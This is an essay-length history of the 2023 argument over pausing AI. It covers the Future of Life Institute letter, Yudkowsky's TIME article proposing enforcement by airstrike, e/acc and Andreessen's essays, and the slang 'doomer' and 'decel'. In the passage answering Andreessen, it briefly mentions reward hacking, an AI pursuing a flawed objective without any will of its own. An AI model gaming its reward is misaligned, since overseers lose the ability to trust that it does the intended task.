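E/acc's supporters saw the letter as the work of doomers. The Institute did take existential risk very seriously, but this evidence suggests that extinction was not the main concern of many of the experts who signed. Effective altruists also disagreed about the letter. On Stein-Perlman's post, several commenters welcomed it, while others found it hasty or feared that it would look like crying wolf. One described the reaction on LessWrong, where many AI safety advocates write, as generally brutal.

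### "Shut it all down"

Masad had predicted in the Space with Grimes that Yudkowsky's message would reach a mass audience that year or the next. It did less than three weeks later, when TIME published an article by Yudkowsky on 29 March, the day the letter made the news. That night, jacquesthibs (2023) linked to the article on the Effective Altruism Forum under its full title, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*.

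Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little and that a six-month pause would do almost nothing. More than sixty years had passed between the first idea of artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, he wrote, and making a superhuman system safe enough not to kill everyone could easily take half as long. His *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments would shut down every large cluster of the chips used to train AI, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap as training became more efficient, and militaries would not be exempt.

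The best-known passage of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* concerns enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building such a cluster, governments should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and nuclear powers to accept "some risk" of such an exchange if that was necessary to stop large training runs.

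The pause letter contained none of this. The Institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused to pause, and did not mention force. But the two texts appeared on the same day, and Yudkowsky presented his as a response to the letter, so readers could easily confuse their proposals.

The press focused on the airstrikes. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, roughly matched Yudkowsky's ranking of the two disasters but left out the difference between risking a war and wanting one. In the article, Vice more fairly criticized him for asking people to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than the likelihood that his own remedy would start a nuclear war.

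On LessWrong, readers of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* argued over whether Yudkowsky had called for violence. His defenders compared the proposal to an arms treaty, which states may enforce without anyone calling its drafters violent. Critics replied that the proposal also covered countries outside the agreement. Such a country would have broken no promise, and bombing it would impose other countries' wishes on it. One commenter added that even the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons had rarely led to the use of force, and that international lawyers had questioned those cases. The critics seem right that Yudkowsky called for violence in some circumstances, though only by governments and after a warning. He did not encourage anyone to attack a data centre on their own.

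The article was very convenient for e/acc. On 12 March, bayeslord's remark about people who hoped for the destruction of chip factories could have passed for a caricature, but by the end of the month a leading AI safety advocate had endorsed bombing data centres in a national magazine.

### An accelerationist answers

There is little firm evidence of what e/acc accounts posted about the letter in April and May, and no parody or counter-letter from the movement became well known. Jezos, bayeslord and Andreessen had set out most of their objections before the letter appeared, but Andreessen did not publish his long written case against the safety advocates until June.

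A commenter on LessWrong gave a fuller reply, describing his view as "probably pretty mainstream within e/acc". The comment is undated, and one man's guess is weak evidence of what a movement believes, but he gave numbers for his reasons, which few people on either side did. He estimated the risk of ruin from AI at about 1%, against the 50% or more that he attributed to Yudkowsky. He thought restrictive rules could delay treatments for ageing by years or decades, causing between 100 million and a billion avoidable deaths. He also feared stagnation, and conflicts in which some countries forced others to give up their chips, which he called "GPU imperialism".

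These objections apply much more to Yudkowsky's ban than to the letter, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously to the accelerationist, that AI would soon prevent all of those deaths, and that a six-month pause would delay this by six months. The pause would then lead to 30 million deaths. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people now alive, so the pause would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% might well expect six months of safety work to achieve that. For someone who puts it at 1%, the pause would have to remove more than a third of the risk, which is a lot to hope for.

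On the same assumptions, a thirty-year ban would lead to about 1.8 billion deaths, and would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 22 percentage points to justify them. Nobody who puts the initial risk at 1%, or even 10%, could accept that trade. The calculation leaves out the commenter's other worries and people not yet born. Counting the unborn would greatly strengthen the case for caution, since extinction would prevent all their lives. Still, a person could consistently sign the Institute's letter and think Yudkowsky's plan would be a disaster, so a successful argument against the plan may not apply to the letter.

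One commenter replied to him that 1% of 8 billion is 80 million people, enough to justify several decades of safety research. That is true, but it supports paying for research, which the accelerationist had not opposed. Another, who was 53, agreed that at 1% he would say "full speed ahead!", but he thought the danger was much greater and accepted that he might die waiting for the medicine. The accelerationist said that people like him needed either to be convinced that the risk was closer to 50% than to 1%, or to be compensated with much more funding for research on ageing, which the older man warmly supported.

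The rest of the conversation was less friendly. After somebody used the word "grifter", the accelerationist said that the world's most famous effective altruist had stolen some of his money, and that "no e/acc person has stolen anything from me". He was apparently referring to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX had gone bankrupt a few months earlier.

Some of the hostility came from confusion about what e/acc opposed. The New Atlantis quotes a post in which bayeslord demanded that people stop tweeting that e/acc was against alignment work. He called such work valuable "reliability engineering" and added that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". Because e/acc welcomed research on safe AI and rejected regulation, it could have found allies among the letter's more doubtful signatories, but insults like these probably made that harder.

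### Opponents of the pause outside e/acc

Many of the best-known objections came from people with no connection to e/acc. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's main AI research team, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against a six-month pause in a public conversation on 7 April. Both accepted regulation of products that use AI but opposed stopping research. LeCun thought human-level AI was still so distant that there was no design yet to make safe. Meta was building large models, so he had an interest in the outcome, but he had argued against fears of runaway AI for years.

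Others objected to the plan's details. Bill Gates said in early April that asking one group to stop would not solve the problem. Later that month, Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical precision about where to pause, and denied an early version's claim that OpenAI was training GPT-5. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes free data for training AI, had launched something close to a counter-petition on 29 March, asking governments to fund a very large public supercomputer so that open research could keep up with the companies. Supporters of e/acc would have liked the support for open research, but presumably not the government funding.

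Researchers in AI ethics also criticized the letter. They thought it gave too much attention to speculative dangers and ignored harms that the industry was already causing, as *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts. Timnit Gebru was among them, although the letter's first footnote cites a paper she co-wrote on the dangers of large language models. She and her colleagues also thought that talk of nearly human machines advertised the companies' products. The Institute's staff replied that they cared about discrimination and misinformation too, and that people could work on both present harms and future dangers.

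The ethics researchers were closer to e/acc than to the Institute on whether AI might soon escape human control. Bristow and colleagues report that these researchers generally consider it negligibly likely or impossible in the foreseeable future. They still wanted strong regulation, because they judged the companies by their past conduct. Bristow and colleagues warn against sorting everyone into two camps, since people who fear future AI and people who study present harms often back the same policies. E/acc's division into accelerationists and decels left out people who thought extinction was a fantasy but wanted much stricter laws for the companies.

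### A second target in May

The labs did not stop, and supporters of a pause began to organise. In May, Joep Meindertsma, who ran a Dutch software company, founded the campaign group PauseAI. Its first protest, outside Microsoft's office in Brussels, drew only a handful of people.

Unlike the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence extinction statement of 30 May recommended no specific policies. People who disagreed about a pause, a regulator or limits on computing power could therefore all sign it. Bengio did, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who had left Google that month. Altman and Hassabis signed too and, according to The New Atlantis, so did leaders at Anthropic and senior executives from Google and Microsoft. In March critics could dismiss some of the letter's backers as people who had fallen behind in AI development, but now leaders of the companies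 that were ahead were warning that their own work might contribute to human extinction.

This was awkward for accelerationists, who often said that the people who feared AI had never built anything. But it also fitted a theory they had held since before the letter. In the Space with Grimes, Masad had predicted that companies would use talk of doom to "pull the ladder up" behind them. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had told a Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models, a rule that a rich company could satisfy more easily than a new one. People outside e/acc also complained about regulatory capture.

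Lab leaders stood to gain from some kinds of regulation, which is a good reason to read their proposals carefully. But their interest is little evidence on whether the danger is real, and it doesn't explain the signatures of Hinton, who had quit his job to speak more freely, or of the many academics who had nothing to sell. The statement proposed no policy, so its opponents had to dispute either the probability of extinction or the honesty of the signatories.

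## How investors and founders took up the label, June to October 2023

In the March Space, Marc Andreessen called himself an accelerationist but wasn't sure he belonged to e/acc. By the end of October he had published two long essays defending technology, and he and several other well-known people in Silicon Valley had put "e/acc" in their profiles.

### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen's first essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), came out on 6 June, a week after the extinction statement. He begins by crediting human intelligence with raising living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He cites no source for that figure, and economic historians usually give much lower ones, but few would dispute that living standards have risen. He argues that AI will add to everybody's intelligence, giving every child a patient tutor and scientists tireless assistants, and that generals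 with better advice will make fewer mistakes and so kill fewer people. He therefore calls the development of AI a "moral obligation".

The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, objected that intelligence has also produced weapons, and that countries at war often want to kill a lot of people. Andreessen accepts part of this. Of the five risks he discusses, he agrees only that AI will help bad people do bad things. He answers that these things are already crimes, and that the police, the armed forces and doctors can use AI for defence. This may work well against fraud, but it is less reassuring about a new disease, since a prosecution afterwards wouldn't undo the deaths.

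Andreessen also asks who wants AI regulated, and borrows his answer from economists who study reform movements. Before American Prohibition, Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they thought it was ruining society. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, grew rich because the ban removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a few approved companies from start-ups and free software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but Congress passed a law that the banks had shaped, and those banks are now much larger.

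Masad and Jezos had made the same complaint in March, with less historical background. Andreessen at least concedes that bootleggers can exploit the Baptists even when the Baptists are right. But he readily reclassifies Baptists as bootleggers, writing that anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. One link in this passage goes to a Stanford report that, as Jacobs pointed out, found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

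Andreessen's main argument against extinction risk is that AI isn't alive. He says evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and it won't develop a will of its own any more than a toaster will. But most of the researchers he was answering didn't expect AI to come alive. They worried about failures such as reward hacking, which don't require a will, just as a chess program can beat people without wanting to win. To answer them, Andreessen needed to show that engineers could keep much more capable programs under control, but he only asserts that people will.

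Andreessen also calls the fear that AI will kill everyone unscientific. He asks what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. These are fair questions, especially for people who were sure of disaster. The second is close to what the Future of Life Institute wanted experts to work out during the pause. Andreessen's own confidence that AI won't kill everyone is no easier to test in advance.

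He writes that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives", but he spends several paragraphs questioning them. He suggests that AI developers who warn of disaster are boasting about the importance of their work, and that professional safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". He describes the wider community as an apocalyptic cult whose rich donors had until recently included Sam Bankman-Fried. The charge of boasting has some force against executives who signed the extinction statement and kept building AI. But whether the community is a cult has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Most of the early signatories of the pause letter whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did not expect an apocalypse, so the description doesn't fit them either.

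### Was the essay an answer to the pause letter?

Andreessen doesn't name the letter or mention e/acc or Jezos, but he complains about people who want "a ban on AI development". Judging by the order of the links, those words lead to The New York Times' *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I* (2023), its report on the letter. If so, he turned a request for a limited pause into a ban on the whole technology. He then links to Yudkowsky's TIME article as an example of people calling for airstrikes, which probably added to the confusion between the letter's proposal and Yudkowsky's.

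Andreessen's essay addresses most of the fears in the letter, including propaganda, lost jobs and machines that escape human control. He explains that better machines let workers produce more, so prices fall, people spend the savings on other things, and new industries hire those who lost their old jobs. This has happened many times, and he expects it to continue even if AI can do all human work, because demand would surge and businesses would hire both people and AI to meet it. But if AI could also do the new jobs more cheaply, it isn't clear why anyone would hire people. He doesn't discuss the letter's proposals, such as audits and legal liability for harm, beyond saying that AI needs no new laws.

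At least some readers took the essay as a reply to the campaign for a pause. On the day it appeared, SiliconANGLE (2023) contrasted it with calls to pause AI. But according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023), Andreessen told the Stratechery podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. That suggests he was thinking at least as much of events in May, when Altman recommended licences to the Senate, as of the March letter, though the letter may have helped create the mood he was complaining about.

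Concern about Washington would also explain why Andreessen ends the essay by saying that the greatest risk of all is that China will win "global AI dominance". He wants American companies, scientists and governments to win it instead. This was a new emphasis, since Jezos and bayeslord wrote about civilisation as a whole and distrusted central direction. It is also hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim that AI is "like air" and that only a totalitarian government could stop it from spreading. If he is right, neither country can expect to dominate AI for long.

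### "e/acc" in the profiles

Nobody seems to have recorded the day Andreessen added "e/acc" to his profile. He most likely added it between the Space of 3 March and 28 July, when Business Insider ran a headline calling it an obscure theory he had embraced. GPT-4, the pause letter, the extinction statement and his own essay all fall within those 21 weeks, so the timing alone can't show what persuaded him.

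Garry Tan runs Y Combinator, which funds and trains new start-ups and has an unusual influence over what young founders consider normal. He had added "e/acc" to his X profile by 7 September, when The Irish Times reported that both he and Andreessen were using the tag there. The article warned that a billionaire's utopia might not suit a worker who had lost a job to AI. On 7 October The Information published an article about e/acc headlined "It's a Cult", which also described the movement as taking over Silicon Valley. In the opening scene, Tan is with Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the note-taking company Notion, and Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive convicted of fraud, and is looking up at a cartoon of a muscular, shirtless man.

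By then e/acc had spread beyond Twitter. *Inside e/acc, the new religion in Silicon Valley*, a Ben's Bites newsletter apparently from that autumn, says Tan and Andreessen joined in the summer. It mentions conferences that Tan and Shkreli attended, and supporters who wanted to turn e/acc into an organised political force. It also says the movement had "recently" turned to fighting AI doomerism. But e/acc's founders had been mocking AI safety advocates since 2022, so "recently" probably reflects what newcomers were noticing more than a change of direction.

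Journalists used different standards for counting someone as a supporter. The New Atlantis names Prucha, Ciaran Lee of the customer-service company Intercom and the science investor Jim O'Neill among those whose attention e/acc had caught, but says that only some of those listed used the tag. On 1 December, Baker-White (2023) wrote in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* that "several dozen" other prominent people had begun "aligning with" the movement, a vague phrase. Sam Altman is hard to classify. He once told Jezos, "you cannot out-accelerate me," according to DT Next's *The Automation Race*, a reprint of a New York Times column. He was joking, and he had also signed the extinction statement.

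### "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

Andreessen (2023) published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October. It is about 5,200 words long and consists mostly of short declarations beginning "We believe". He argues that everything good depends on economic growth, which can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are shrinking and resources have limits, he sees technology as the only lasting source. He considers markets the best way to develop it, for much the same reasons that Jezos and bayeslord had given in 2022.

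Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land and says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as the deliberate propulsion of technology. He never calls it "effective", and he leaves out entropy and the will of the universe. Land expected machine intelligence to outgrow human purposes, but Andreessen insists that the machine "works for us" and that people will always be its masters. Although Andreessen was Jezos's best-known supporter, he imagines a more human future. He wants the Earth to hold 50 billion people or more, while Jezos thought intelligence would eventually leave biological bodies behind.

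Andreessen's most notorious claim in the manifesto is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He doesn't estimate how many deaths a delay would cause or how likely AI is to kill people, so readers can't weigh the harm of delay against the risk that worried advocates of a pause. The same reasoning would condemn drug trials. Some patients die while regulators wait for trial results, but hardly anyone calls the regulators murderers, because untested drugs kill people too. Advocates of a pause thought advanced AI was a similar case. By calling delay murder, Andreessen assumes they were wrong about the danger instead of arguing it.

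In Citation Needed, Molly White read the passage as an attack on anyone who wants guardrails on technology. Strictly, Andreessen is writing about slowing AI down, but his list of enemies makes her reading reasonable. He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and that these ideas have supplied a "mass demoralization campaign" for sixty years under various names. "Existential risk" is the first of twelve names, and others include sustainability, social responsibility, tech ethics and "risk management". Later he adds socialism, bureaucracy, monopolies and universities that have lost touch with the real world.

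The manifesto therefore includes AI safety advocates, but as recent additions to a large group of opponents, most of them longer-standing. Andreessen writes more about nuclear power than about any danger from AI, and thinks abandoning nuclear power may have been the West's most catastrophic mistake in his lifetime. He mentions neither the pause letter nor the Future of Life Institute. He groups deceleration with de-growth and depopulation as one "nihilistic wish" for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death". That is a poor description of people who fear extinction, especially the longtermists among them, many of whom hope for an enormous future population.

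The manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints of techno-optimism" for readers to study. @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first because the list is alphabetical, with Twitter handles before ordinary names. Still, Andreessen had put two pseudonymous accounts in the same list as Adam Smith and Ada Lovelace, less than eighteen months after one of the accounts joked about inventing a philosophy. The list also includes Land and John Galt, the hero of an Ayn Rand novel.

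According to The Ankler, the manifesto "mainstreamed" e/acc and people on X discussed it for weeks, though it barely registered in Hollywood. 404 Media's later article *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* says that Andreessen only formalised what many executives and posters on Twitter already thought. Both accounts can be true, since he added few ideas but reached people who had never heard of Jezos.

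### Klein's criticism

The first responses were mostly hostile. Andreessen had claimed that techno-optimism was neither political nor utopian, and the next day Fortune published *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023). Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a ‘Saint’ in Unhinged Manifesto* objected to another name on the list, evidently Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian futurist poet who later helped to write the Fascists' founding programme. Some people who liked technology were also displeased, and within four days Fortune's *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism* (Jones, 2023) described an effort there to rescue the case for optimism from Andreessen.

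The most substantial reply to Andreessen was *The Reactionary Futurism of Marc Andreessen* (Klein, 2023), published on 26 October by the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein. Klein thought Andreessen's views on technology were crude, but found his combination of a reactionary's disgust with modern society and a futurist's excitement about what comes next distinctive. He agreed that governments had regulated nuclear power too heavily and that the left has trouble appreciating individual achievement. But he noticed that Andreessen ignored the rapid progress of solar, wind and battery power despite his interest in clean energy. Klein credited public policy with that progress, and suspected that Andreessen left it out because it would have made heroes of the people he saw as villains.

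This is Klein's best point, because anyone can check it. Andreessen calls nuclear fission the "silver bullet" for clean energy and doesn't mention solar power. Competition between manufacturers did much to lower the price of solar panels, as a defender could point out, but governments also created much of the early demand, and the manifesto doesn't account for a success that needed both.

Klein's other main argument was that the manifesto was "accelerationist in affect" but the opposite in practice, because its contempt for so much of society would turn people against growth and the politics that supports it. Grimes had told the founders much the same about their jokes in March. Neither offered much evidence, and the effect would be hard to measure, but both were warning people who shared some of their hopes for technology.

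Andreessen doesn't seem to have answered Klein in public. He discussed the manifesto with his business partner in Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), *Why It’s Time to Be A Techno-Optimist*, but their firm posted that conversation on 21 October, five days before Klein's column. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen earlier in the year, also wrote a response with counterarguments. The manifesto lists a belief in "free discourse" among its values, but according to *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, Andreessen blocked Patel on Twitter.

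### What investors stood to gain

Andreessen was open about his business interest, writing in the June essay that he and his firm were "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they could. He also called for start-ups to compete without government help or hindrance, and for open-source AI to face no regulatory barriers. Investors in small companies have a reason to oppose licences, which favour large ones. Tan had a similar interest, since Y Combinator's returns depend on the eventual value of its start-ups.

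Critics went further and inferred that the investors held these views because of their financial interests. Disconnect pointed out that Andreessen's firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency, and argued that AI was the new story to replace crypto after its collapse. The newsletter FutureParty remarked that e/acc would make its famous supporters extraordinarily rich. Jacobs complained that Andreessen questioned everyone's motives except his own. The timing fits Disconnect's account, but it would also fit an investor who was simply excited by ChatGPT, and Andreessen had been arguing for more technology for years. The investors' financial interests are documented, but nobody has shown that the investors would have believed anything different without them.

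The theory of Baptists and bootleggers also applies to opponents of AI rules, although Andreessen doesn't say so. People who sincerely believe in progress can campaign against rules, while investors profit from not having them. By his own reasoning, readers should judge both groups' arguments on their merits.

In the manifesto, Andreessen answers the charge of greed by citing the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of new technology keep only about 2% of its economic value. If AI follows that pattern, the public would gain about fifty times as much as the companies and their backers. This is a strong reply to people who think profit is theft, but it doesn't address the safety advocates' objection, because an average over past inventions can't show whether a new one carries a small chance of an enormous loss.

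### What the label offered everyone else

Requiring a licence to train large AI models would have made little direct difference to companies that sell note-taking or customer-service software, so founders like Prucha and Lee had less at stake than Andreessen did. There is little on record about why they were interested. The New Atlantis describes the tag as a sign of solidarity. By using it, people showed other founders that they were on the side of those who build things.

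FutureParty suggested that big technology companies might soon use the label to decide whom to hire, but gave no example of anyone hired that way. There is better evidence that some people found a sense of purpose in the label. Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer who organised an e/acc gathering for about 65 people, told The Independent that building AI was literally in line with the "thermodynamic will of the universe".

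Supporters also brought their own causes. According to the column reprinted in DT Next, e/acc gradually broadened beyond AI as some of its leaders pushed for cryptocurrencies or nuclear fusion. Someone who joined because of fusion was more likely to be annoyed with nuclear regulators than with the Future of Life Institute, and may not have had a firm opinion about GPT-4.

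## "Decel", "doomer" and the movement's jokes

Supporters of e/acc could use the same names for their opponents whether they cared mostly about fusion or about GPT-4. They called anyone who thought AI might well kill everybody a "doomer", and anyone who wanted to slow technology down a "decel", short for "decelerationist". People outside e/acc picked up both words during 2023.

### "Doomer" before the AI argument

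"Doomer" is much older than e/acc. In the 2000s, people on internet forums discussed peak oil, the idea that world oil production would soon reach its maximum and then fall. They used "doomer" for anyone who expected industrial civilisation to collapse as a result. Some doomers accepted the name cheerfully and stored food.

In 2018, anonymous users of the message board 4chan drew "the doomer" as a young man with a black woollen hat, tired eyes and a cigarette. He was one of a set of cartoon characters with rhyming names, including the boomer and the zoomer. Unlike the doomers who made forecasts about oil, he had given up on work, love and the future in general. Many people who shared the picture felt some sympathy for him.

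By early 2023 people arguing about AI were using "doomer" in both senses. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, a Space held on 3 March, Jezos said that mathematicians and physicists can fall into a "doomer rabbit hole" and end up nihilistic, and he called his depressed friends "doomerpilled". To be "pilled" is to be converted to an outlook, after the red pill that lets the hero of the film *The Matrix* see the world as it is. Jezos was using "doomer" in a sense close to the cartoon. Later in the conversation, bayeslord mentioned "AI doomer people" alongside effective altruists and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, meaning a camp with a position on AI.

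Treating a position as a gloomy mood invites comfort or a joke when the position calls for an answer. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and goes to work happily every morning is a doomer only in bayeslord's sense, but the word still makes people think of the cartoon.

### "Decel" and its ending

The earliest firmly dated uses of "decel" seem to come from the same Space. Jezos used "decel psyop" (short for psychological operation, or military propaganda) to describe what he saw as a campaign of pessimism by people who wanted control. Masad, who was not one of the founders, said, "The problem is the decels." An unidentified speaker asked what policies the decels were proposing. Nobody asked what the word meant, so it had probably been in use for some time among people who listened to the founders. The pause letter became public more than three weeks later, so it cannot be the source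 of either word.

"Decel" sounds like "incel", short for "involuntary celibate", and Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* describes it as "presumably" a play on that word. Incels are men in online communities who resent having no sexual partner and often blame women for it, and a few have carried out mass killings. The abbreviation could also have an innocent origin, since engineers have long written "accel" and "decel" on motor controls and many of the accelerationists were engineers.

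"Decel" is almost certainly a play on "incel", because related words have the same ending. In the Twitter Space, Jezos warned against giving "doomercel people" control of search engines and chatbots. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés lists "safetycels" as people who want a safety-first approach to technology. Neither word is an abbreviation, so their "-cel" can only have come from "incel".

According to The Verge, incels used slang to show that they belonged, because 4chan users posted anonymously. "Decel" could work the same way for e/acc, at least until outsiders learned it. It also carries a faint suggestion of sexual failure, which is hard to rebut without looking ridiculous.

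### Who picked the words up, and when

The letter could still have spread the words without creating them. It gave people on Twitter more than a thousand signatories to apply them to, and Yudkowsky's article the same day gave them a vivid example of a doomer. But most evidence of outsiders using the words comes from months later.

Andreessen used the word "doomers" in his June essay. In the first week of October, the economics blogger Noah Smith opened his Noahpinion post *Don't be a decel* by explaining that "decel" was derogatory slang from the e/acc community. He evidently thought that many of his readers would still not know the word more than six months after the letter.

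OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Two days later, Lichtenberg (2023) opened a Fortune article about Andreessen and the dismissal by referring to "the doomers" and accelerationists as though they were familiar groups. TechCrunch's *Effective accelerationism, doomers, decels, and how to flaunt your AI priors* (2023), published on 20 November, told readers that they needed to understand these perspectives "especially now", because of the dismissal. ("Priors" are beliefs held before seeing new evidence.)

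The words therefore seem to have reached headlines because journalists needed to explain a boardroom fight. If the letter had been the main cause, they should have been common in the press in April. A handful of articles is a poor sample, though, and "doomer", already ordinary slang, probably spread faster than "decel". Weekly tweet counts from before and after 28 March would be much better evidence.

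Smith also changed what "decel" covered. He applied it first to opponents of Covid vaccines, because the inventors of mRNA vaccines had just won a Nobel Prize, and then to people who campaign against solar power. He thought the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s was perhaps the most successful decel movement of modern times. When he discussed AI, he focused mainly on the fear of losing jobs, and he dismissed the fear of extinction as the screaming of "a few online 'rationalists'".

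Some readers of Noahpinion (2023) objected in the comments. One listed Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as people who took the danger seriously, and said that carelessness about real risks was not "owning the decels". Another argued that relying entirely on wind and solar power would make energy more expensive and slow the economy, so the people Smith was attacking would see him as the decelerationist. A third asked how anyone could be sure that AI wouldn't cause a disaster, and added, "I don't like being a 'decel'".

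### A name in place of an answer

Accelerationists used "decel" for a wide range of people. In the Space, Masad used it for rich people in the West who, he thought, kept poorer countries from using basic technology, while Jezos used it for anyone who wanted central control. According to The New Atlantis, the typical decel in the technology industry is an employee of a large company who prefers promotions to making history. Santiago Cortés defines decels as "de-growthers", people who think that rich economies should stop growing or shrink. In a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast under his real name, Guillaume Verdon, Jezos described a "decel mind virus complex", a pattern he saw behind many different ideologies.

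Many of these people disagree with one another. Supporters of degrowth object to economic growth, while longtermists, as Truthdig points out, may want a technological paradise and fear losing it through badly built AI. Ethics critics such as Gebru reject the talk of extinction, and an official drafting rules for medical software may have no opinion on these disputes. An essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog describes several factions that attack one another in public and compete for power.

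Critics of both main camps fit the scheme especially badly. In *The real AI fight*, Doctorow (2023) complained that effective altruists and effective accelerationists agreed about "something genuinely stupid". He filed the post under "criti-hype", a word for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts about its own products. Molly White, who also criticised both movements, wrote in Citation Needed that accelerationists dismissed warnings by calling the people who gave them "doomers" or "decels". Of the two labels, only "decel" could apply to Doctorow, who didn't share the doomers' fears.

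Smith called opponents of vaccines, solar power and AI all "decels". He had good evidence that Covid vaccines saved lives and that solar panels had become cheap, so grouping the three let the weakness of the first two groups' arguments count against the third. But AI safety advocates had generally not opposed vaccines or solar panels.

Elon Musk had signed the pause letter and called for AI regulation for years, which should have made him the most famous decel, yet the founders praised him in the Space. On the podcast, Verdon admitted that there was "somewhat" of a contradiction. He explained that Musk wanted AI companies to keep one another in check, and told listeners to look at Musk's actions as well as his words. Musk's building rockets and starting an AI company apparently counted for more than his signature, so "decel" seems to describe a type of person at least as much as an opinion.

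The speakers in the Space had several theories about this type. Andreessen said that evolution had given people a fear circuit but no circuit for optimism, because experimenting was too risky for early societies. He also invoked what the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche called slave morality, and bayeslord suggested Protestant guilt. Masad thought that people with no discipline in their own lives wanted a world government to provide it: "They want a daddy in control." When Masad asked whether anyone could name a rationalist who had made something useful, bayeslord offered Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction.

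Each theory may be true of some people, but none helps show whether engineers can control a system cleverer than they are. An opponent could make the same kind of argument by saying that start-up founders are young men who enjoy risk.

On the podcast, Verdon argued that temperament matters because pessimism is "hyperstitious", a word from Nick Land's circle at Warwick for ideas that help make themselves true. He thought that if talented people expect a bad future, they won't build anything, and the future will be worse for it. This is plausible for start-ups and perhaps for economic growth, but a warning can also prevent the disaster it predicts. Before the year 2000, programmers repaired a great deal of old software because others had warned that it would fail when the date changed. Fear of AI has led to safety research, but it also helped persuade OpenAI's founders to build their own laboratory.

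Supporters of e/acc could also reply that all this was banter. Jezos said in the Space that e/accs and effective altruists went to the same parties and had interesting conversations. On the podcast he acknowledged that both movements were trying to do good but disagreed about how to measure it. "Doomer" is a mild insult by Twitter's standards, and some people who fear AI call themselves doomers.

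This is a fair defence of much of the teasing, but parts of the Space were not banter. Andreessen asked what might make the quarrel violent and brought up Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people in a bombing campaign against industrial society. Andreessen, a prominent young technologist during the bombings, said he had not opened physical mail since. He argued that someone who literally believed the world was ending would do anything to stop it. His fear was understandable, but it turned "doomer" from a joke about gloomy people into a name for people who might be dangerous. bayeslord disavowed all violence in the name of e/acc.

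Opponents of accelerationism were just as harsh. Munger (2023) published *Accelerationism is Terrorism* the day after Andreessen's manifesto came out, and Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* followed in 2025. Andreessen had called AI safety advocates a cult, and in The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* the political scientist Henry Farrell wrote that the backlash against them was becoming a "religion of the engineers". One of Smith's readers called accelerationism nihilistic, the word Andreessen's manifesto used for deceleration. "Terrorism" is a far worse accusation than "decel", but none of these phrases became everyday slang, perhaps because they are too long for a quick reply.

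*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured such name-calling on Reddit, mostly in later years. It covered 931,640 posts from 25 communities, dating from November 2022 to June 2026, and used a language model, checked against human judgements, to identify toxic posts, meaning rude or disrespectful ones. In communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, 30% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. In the pro-AI communities, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who opposed AI. Many of these quarrels were about AI art, so the figures are weak evidence about e/acc itself, but they suggest that insulting opponents is common where people gather to defend AI.

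### Designing an idea to spread

On the podcast, Verdon explained the jokes by saying that algorithms decide what information people see, and so what they believe. Around the end of 2021 he thought the algorithms were amplifying pessimism, so he set out to make optimism spread as well. A meme, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's original sense, is an idea that passes from person to person and competes with others, as genes do. Verdon spoke of engineering "high memetic fitness packets", meaning messages built to win that competition. In the Space he had called this the "inverse design" of a culture, which means choosing the desired behaviour and working back to the beliefs that would produce it.

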